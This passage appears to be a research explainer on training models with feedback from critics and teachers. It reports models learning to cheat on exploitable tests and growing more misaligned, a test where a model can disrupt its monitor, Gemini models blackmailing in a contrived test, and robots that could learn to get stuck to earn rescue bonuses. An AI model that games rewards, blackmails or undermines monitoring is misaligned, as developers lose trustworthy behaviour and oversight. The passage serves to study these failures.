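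*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced this spread in a simpler, public environment, with four or five separate training runs for each condition. Models that learned to cheat during RL became more misaligned in other tests. Training in environments where cheating wasn't rewarded reduced the effect, so RL alone doesn't account for it.

The spread also depended on the model's training instructions. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The scores still favour cheating, but the model now has permission to cheat, and in this case it became less misaligned in other situations. What a model learns from a score thus depends partly on what the rewarded act means in context. A critic who rewards a forbidden shortcut may teach the model to disregard rules in general, even if nobody involved holds that value.

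The researchers also tried to get the same protection from invented documents, like those that Højmark and colleagues used. Tests suggested that the models had absorbed the intended belief, yet learning to cheat still made them more misaligned. Reading the documents also made them somewhat more misaligned at the outset, though most of that increase came from one test in which the model can disrupt the system monitoring it. These findings call for some caution about the o3 results, since a belief that a model can repeat may not guide everything it does. But a belief with little influence would tend to shrink the gap between two copies of a model, so it can't easily explain the large gap in the late version of o3.

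Signs of cheating may appear before the cheating does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed models through RL on programming tasks with tests they could exploit. It tracked whether a model judged its own solution to be correct, recognised that the tests were only a stand-in for correctness, and reasoned about how to exploit them. These signs predicted when sustained cheating would start and how severe it would become. They also rose and fell with misalignment outside programming, though this is only a correlation across versions of the models. Developers who watched for these signs could fix a faulty score before the model had learned much from it.

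## What happens when the critic is weak, wrong or biased?

Critics make mistakes whether they write answers or score them. Suppose a critic believes that the maximum daily dose of a painkiller is twice the real figure. A model that imitates the critic's rewrites will state the wrong dose, and a model trained on the critic's scores will too, because answers with the wrong dose score highest.

The methods differ more when the critic is better at judging than at doing. If a critic recognises good answers but writes clumsily, a model trained on the critic's rewrites learns the clumsiness. Similarly, weak editors in Misra and colleagues' experiment barely helped the model that imitated their summaries. A model trained on the critic's scores can end up writing better than the critic, but it will also exploit any errors in the critic's judgment.

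### Rewarding a robot for being left alone

A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has recognised the danger, but a car that imitates the driver learns only to brake at the last moment. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the decision to take over as the training signal, regardless of how good the driver's action was. The method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. It then uses RL to make interventions rare, and needs no other measure of success.

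Their theory gives the expert one policy for acting, π_exp, and another for judging, π_ref. The expert usually steps in when, by the standard of π_ref, the learner's action is worse than the expert's own by more than δ. Let *V* be the expected reward on the real task, with each later step discounted by a factor γ, and let *V*\* be the best possible value. The learner π then satisfies

$$V^*-V(\pi)\le\min\{V^*-V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\,V^*-V(\pi_{\mathrm{exp}})\}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

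where ε is how often the learner's actions differ from the expert's or the judge's, whichever is more. The matching bound for DAgger contains only the gap to π_exp. If the best possible value is 100, the judging policy is worth 90 and the expert's own behaviour is worth 40, the main term is 10 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger. If the expert judges no better than they act, the main terms are equal.

These are upper limits on the shortfall, so they don't guarantee that RLIF does better on every task. The theorem also assumes that the expert's own behaviour would never trigger an intervention, which is hard to reconcile with an expert who judges far better than they act.

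Luo and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts on three tasks: rotating a pen in a robotic hand, walking and hopping. These experts could act badly but still judged well when to step in. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over at will and the learner imitates the expert's actions. A score of 100 means complete success on the pen task and the level of a strong reference expert on the other two.

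| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 36 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking, 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 20 |
| Walking, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping, 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 39 |
| Hopping, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

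In walking and hopping, RLIF's scores barely depended on the expert's skill, while imitation methods did much worse with weak experts. RLIF was more sensitive to how well the expert judged actions. In walking with the weakest expert, its score fell from 103 to 67 when those judgments were based on a mediocre policy, and to 34 when they were based on a poor one. Imitation could match RLIF when the expert was excellent. HG-DAgger scored 113 in walking when the best expert took over at random for about 85% of the steps.

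The experiment may overstate how much the learner gained from interventions, because every method also started with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations. Cloning these demonstrations alone scored 65 in hopping, so the imitators did worse with corrections from the two weaker experts than with no corrections. RLIF gave every step of the demonstrations the highest reward, which must have helped it too. Even when interventions came at random and carried no information about mistakes, RLIF scored 75 with the weakest hopping expert.

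RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. It took 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole, and then succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials.

### People don't step in right after a mistake

RLIF should work when the timing of an intervention shows which action was bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's latest action fell about as far short of the best available one when people took over as it did at other times. People took over after a stretch in which the robot made no progress or lost ground. A penalty on the last step before a takeover will therefore often fall on a reasonable action.

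The corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations, and often followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that imitates them may mix two plans that each work on their own.

The researchers then had four people train robots with six methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed, while HG-DAgger learned something, but the quality of the corrections limited it. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite order with simulated experts. RLIF may have succeeded earlier with a real operator because those attempts lasted at most 50 steps, so a penalty couldn't land very far from the mistake. One of the newer tasks took about 400 steps.

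Q-OIL combines corrections with a reward for completing the task. It adds a small bonus to each step in which a person is in control, so the robot explores what the person did without having to copy it exactly. With a simple bonus, the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued, because RL credits earlier steps with the rewards that follow them. For example, with a discount of 0.99 per step, a bonus of 0.5 adds about 0.45 to the value of an action ten steps earlier. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by training two value estimates. One includes the bonus for the current step and guides the robot's choices. The other contains only the task reward, and both estimates use it to value later steps.

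The method raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points over the alternatives, with about 30% less human effort. In a two-armed task of putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while imitation plus RL without the bonus never succeeded. The bonus also fades as the robot improves, because people step in less. The task reward ultimately determines what the robot learns, so poor corrections do little lasting harm. *OHP-RL* (2026) similarly uses interventions as a reference that shapes RL updates rather than as demonstrations.

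### Small models as their own critics

In constitutional revision the model critiques its own answers, so a weak model gets weak corrections. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Anthropic's method with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of the original model. The model trained first on about 10,000 rewrites of its own answers to harmful questions, then with DPO on 5,000 pairs of its answers. The stronger GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer in each pair.

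The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average helpfulness score in conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because its second replies scored a full point lower. Zhang tested only the finished model, so it isn't clear how much of either change came from the model's own corrections and how much from GPT-4o's choices.

The finished model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang blames the rewrites, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model was trained to imitate the emojis as much as the safety advice, and it seems to have learned repetition in general. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term that usually refers to models that degenerate after repeated rounds of training on their own output. This happened after one round, so it looks more like ordinary imitation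 of bad data. Zhang suggests cleaning the rewrites first but hasn't tested this.

Some small models can't produce useful corrections. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 90 harmful requests, criticise their answers and rewrite them. They first disabled the models' habit of refusing, so that any improvement would come from the critique. The two models built on Llama became much less harmful after rewriting. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1, though, often noticed the harm but only added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

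Disabling refusals may have damaged some critics more than others. Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 74% to 54%, close to guessing, because it now almost always denied that anything was wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that Qwen models are naturally poor critics. Qwen2.5 could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test, which shows that a model can have the knowledge to judge an answer but fail to use it when writing a critique. The researchers didn't train any model on the rewrites, but one trained on Llama 3.1's would presumably learn to add warnings to dangerous instructions.

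### When a stronger teacher gives bad advice

A teacher model can be more capable than its student and still give it a wrong training signal. In on-policy distillation, if the student's wrong solution resembles the teacher's own writing, the teacher may give it a higher probability than the student did, and training then makes it more likely. Training may also make a correct solution less likely if it uses an unusual approach.

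The teacher may also prefer a step that the student can't follow up. Suppose a student succeeds on 50% of attempts with a simple method and 10% with a clever one, which the teacher could finish reliably. The student uses the simple method 90% of the time, so it succeeds on 46% of attempts overall. The teacher uses the clever method 90% of the time. A small update towards the teacher might raise the student's use of the clever method from 10% to 17%, which would lower its overall success rate to 43%.

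In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 512 mathematics solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter student model. In each solution, they found the token on which the student and a stronger teacher disagreed most, replaced it with the teacher's choice and let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these changes may have little to do with the teacher's choice, since almost any change partway through a long solution can alter the ending. The researchers don't report a comparison with arbitrary replacements.

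Their remedy weights each of the teacher's suggestions by its advantage for the student. For a token *a* in context *h*,

$$A(h,a)=P(\text{success}\mid h,a)-P(\text{success}\mid h)$$

where the student finishes the solution in both cases. In the example, the clever method has an advantage of −0.36 and the simple one +0.04. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small enough update with these weights never lowers the success rate. With the same step size as before, the student's use of the clever method falls to 7% and its success rate rises to 47%. They also prove that just adding an RL reward to ordinary distillation gives no such guarantee.

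The method estimates the advantages from the student's existing attempts and final scores, so it doesn't need extra attempts for every suggestion. With a stronger model as the teacher, it scored 78.4% on held-out problems from the training collection, compared with 73.2% for ordinary distillation and 71.8% for GRPO. But in one biology experiment where the teacher was the same model with access to the solution, the new method lowered the score from 36% to 32%, while ordinary distillation raised it to 44%. The example of the clever method also suggests that a student steered away from that method now may never practise it enough to finish it reliably.

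### Checking the teacher against the result

A simpler remedy is to ignore the teacher whenever its overall verdict on a solution contradicts the result. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, average the distillation weights over a whole solution τ written by the student:

$$G=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\log\frac{\pi_T(\tau)}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}$$

The method keeps a correct solution only if the teacher assigns it at least as high a probability as the student does, and a wrong one only if the teacher assigns it no higher a probability than the student does. This raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter student on seven mathematics tests from 44.3% to 49.4%, with almost no extra computation.

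The filter discarded 49% of solutions with this student and 68% with another. Averaged over the student's own text, the distillation weight is negative whenever the two models differ, and *G* was below zero for more than 92% of solutions with each student. It follows that nearly nine in ten of the discarded solutions were correct ones that the teacher found less likely than the student did. The discard rates therefore don't mean that the teacher was wrong about half the time or more.

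A student trained only on the discarded solutions still improved from 26.3% to 43.4%. The filter may help mainly because it stops training from penalising correct answers but still lets it penalise wrong ones.

The gain also seems to depend on the models. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran the filter with a different teacher and two smaller students. The filter did worse than ordinary distillation in five of six comparisons.

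Ai and colleagues collect attempts and teacher probabilities once and reuse them, so any bad advice from the teacher is repeated throughout training. They first train the student only on problems that the teacher solved. They then measure whether this training made the student's stored attempts at the other problems more or less likely, and give more weight to attempts that became steadily more likely. The larger student's score rose from 66.4% to 69.1% on one competition test and by about two points on each of the other four tests.

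All three remedies add a score to a correction, so they need some way to check answers. They suit mathematics and programming, but they can't help when the teacher is the only available judge of what counts as good advice.

### Preferences that come along with the feedback

A teacher can give sound advice and still pass on unrelated habits. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a setup in which a judge writes feedback on the student's answer and a teacher reads the feedback before supplying token probabilities. If the feedback asks for a liver warning and the teacher tends to use bulleted lists, ordinary distillation teaches the student to include the warning and to use bulleted lists.

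Their remedy is to ask the teacher twice, with and without the feedback, and to teach only the difference. Let *p* be the teacher's probability for a token without the feedback and *q* its probability with it. The token's score is

$$d=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q-p}{1-p} & \text{if } q\ge p\\[2ex]\dfrac{q-p}{p} & \text{if } q<p\end{cases}$$

If the feedback raises the teacher's probability of "usually" from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.5, because the probability has moved halfway from 0.2 to 1. If the teacher gives bullet points the same probability with and without the feedback, their score is zero. The training target multiplies the student's own probability for each token by *e*^(β*d*), where *d* is the token's score and β sets the strength, and rescales the results to sum to one. When the feedback changes none of the teacher's probabilities, the target is the student's own distribution.

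The change in log-probability is a more obvious score, but it exaggerates small changes to unlikely tokens. Suppose feedback raises the right token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The wrong token's log-probability rises about six times as much as the right one's. Moeini and colleagues' measure gives the right token 0.6 and the wrong one 0.002.

One test used the method to teach a model 20 invented facts through feedback alone. The model recalled 98% of them, compared with 61% for ordinary distillation from a teacher that read the same feedback. On tests of science and tool use, the gains ranged from 14 points in chemistry to less than one in biology and materials science. All of these tests measure how well the student learned the task, so they don't show whether it picked up fewer of the teacher's habits. The method also trains the student on some answers written by the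 teacher, which may account for part of the improvement. The argument that the method blocks unwanted preferences is mainly mathematical.

### Replacing bad answers works better than deleting them

Developers often try to keep a teacher model's unwanted behaviours out of a student model by deleting the training answers that show them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that this works surprisingly poorly in preliminary experiments on two behaviours of Gemini models. These were blackmail in a contrived test and date confusion, in which the model expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when it summarises a recent document.

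The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and had different models answer them. It then trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers. Both habits appeared after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on the answers from Olmo's training data, which two other models had written. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the answers.

To find out which answers mattered, the team mixed the two sets. For date confusion, it singled out 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it singled out 540 for which either answer involved playing a role. The pattern was the same for both habits:

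| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the habit appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo data | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo data | No |

Changing who answered 5% to 7% of the prompts could therefore add or remove a habit, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A likely reason is that deletion leaves the model with no examples of how to act in those situations, so it generalizes from the other answers, while replacement gives it examples of a different way to act. The team can't yet tell whether the remaining answers contain milder, hard-to-spot versions of the habit, or whether the model infers from them what kind of character it is and bases the rest of its behavior on that.

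Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. The student blackmailed more often even when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 prompts, on which at least one of the two answers was a refusal, and the other 99% of the data came from Olmo. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that the student learns this broader tendency.

Gemini tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. This tendency became weaker with the new prompts no matter who had answered them, so not every habit depended on the writer.

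### Could the answers carry a hidden signal?

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, seems like a possible explanation for why filtering fails. They told a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. If ordinary answers carry traits in this way, checking them for signs of bad behaviour won't catch the problem.

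Google DeepMind's team gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. Subliminal learning is thought to require a teacher and student that started from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The students also showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, although teachers with more of a habit tended to produce students with more of it. A direct transfer of traits would be unlikely to weaken one habit and strengthen the other.

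Subliminal learning also seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in small open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a limited adjustment to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the adjustment. In one experiment, a teacher model with a preference for wolves generated the numbers. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers at rank 32, compared with 9% before training, but in only 1% at rank 2 and 10% at rank 512. In their tests of animal preferences, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

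The effect also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and testing. When the researchers removed the prompt at test time, the rank-32 student named wolves only 13% of the time. Still, the effect may not be an artifact of LoRA, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But date confusion in Gemini doesn't seem to need a hidden channel, since the answers that mattered most mentioned dates openly.
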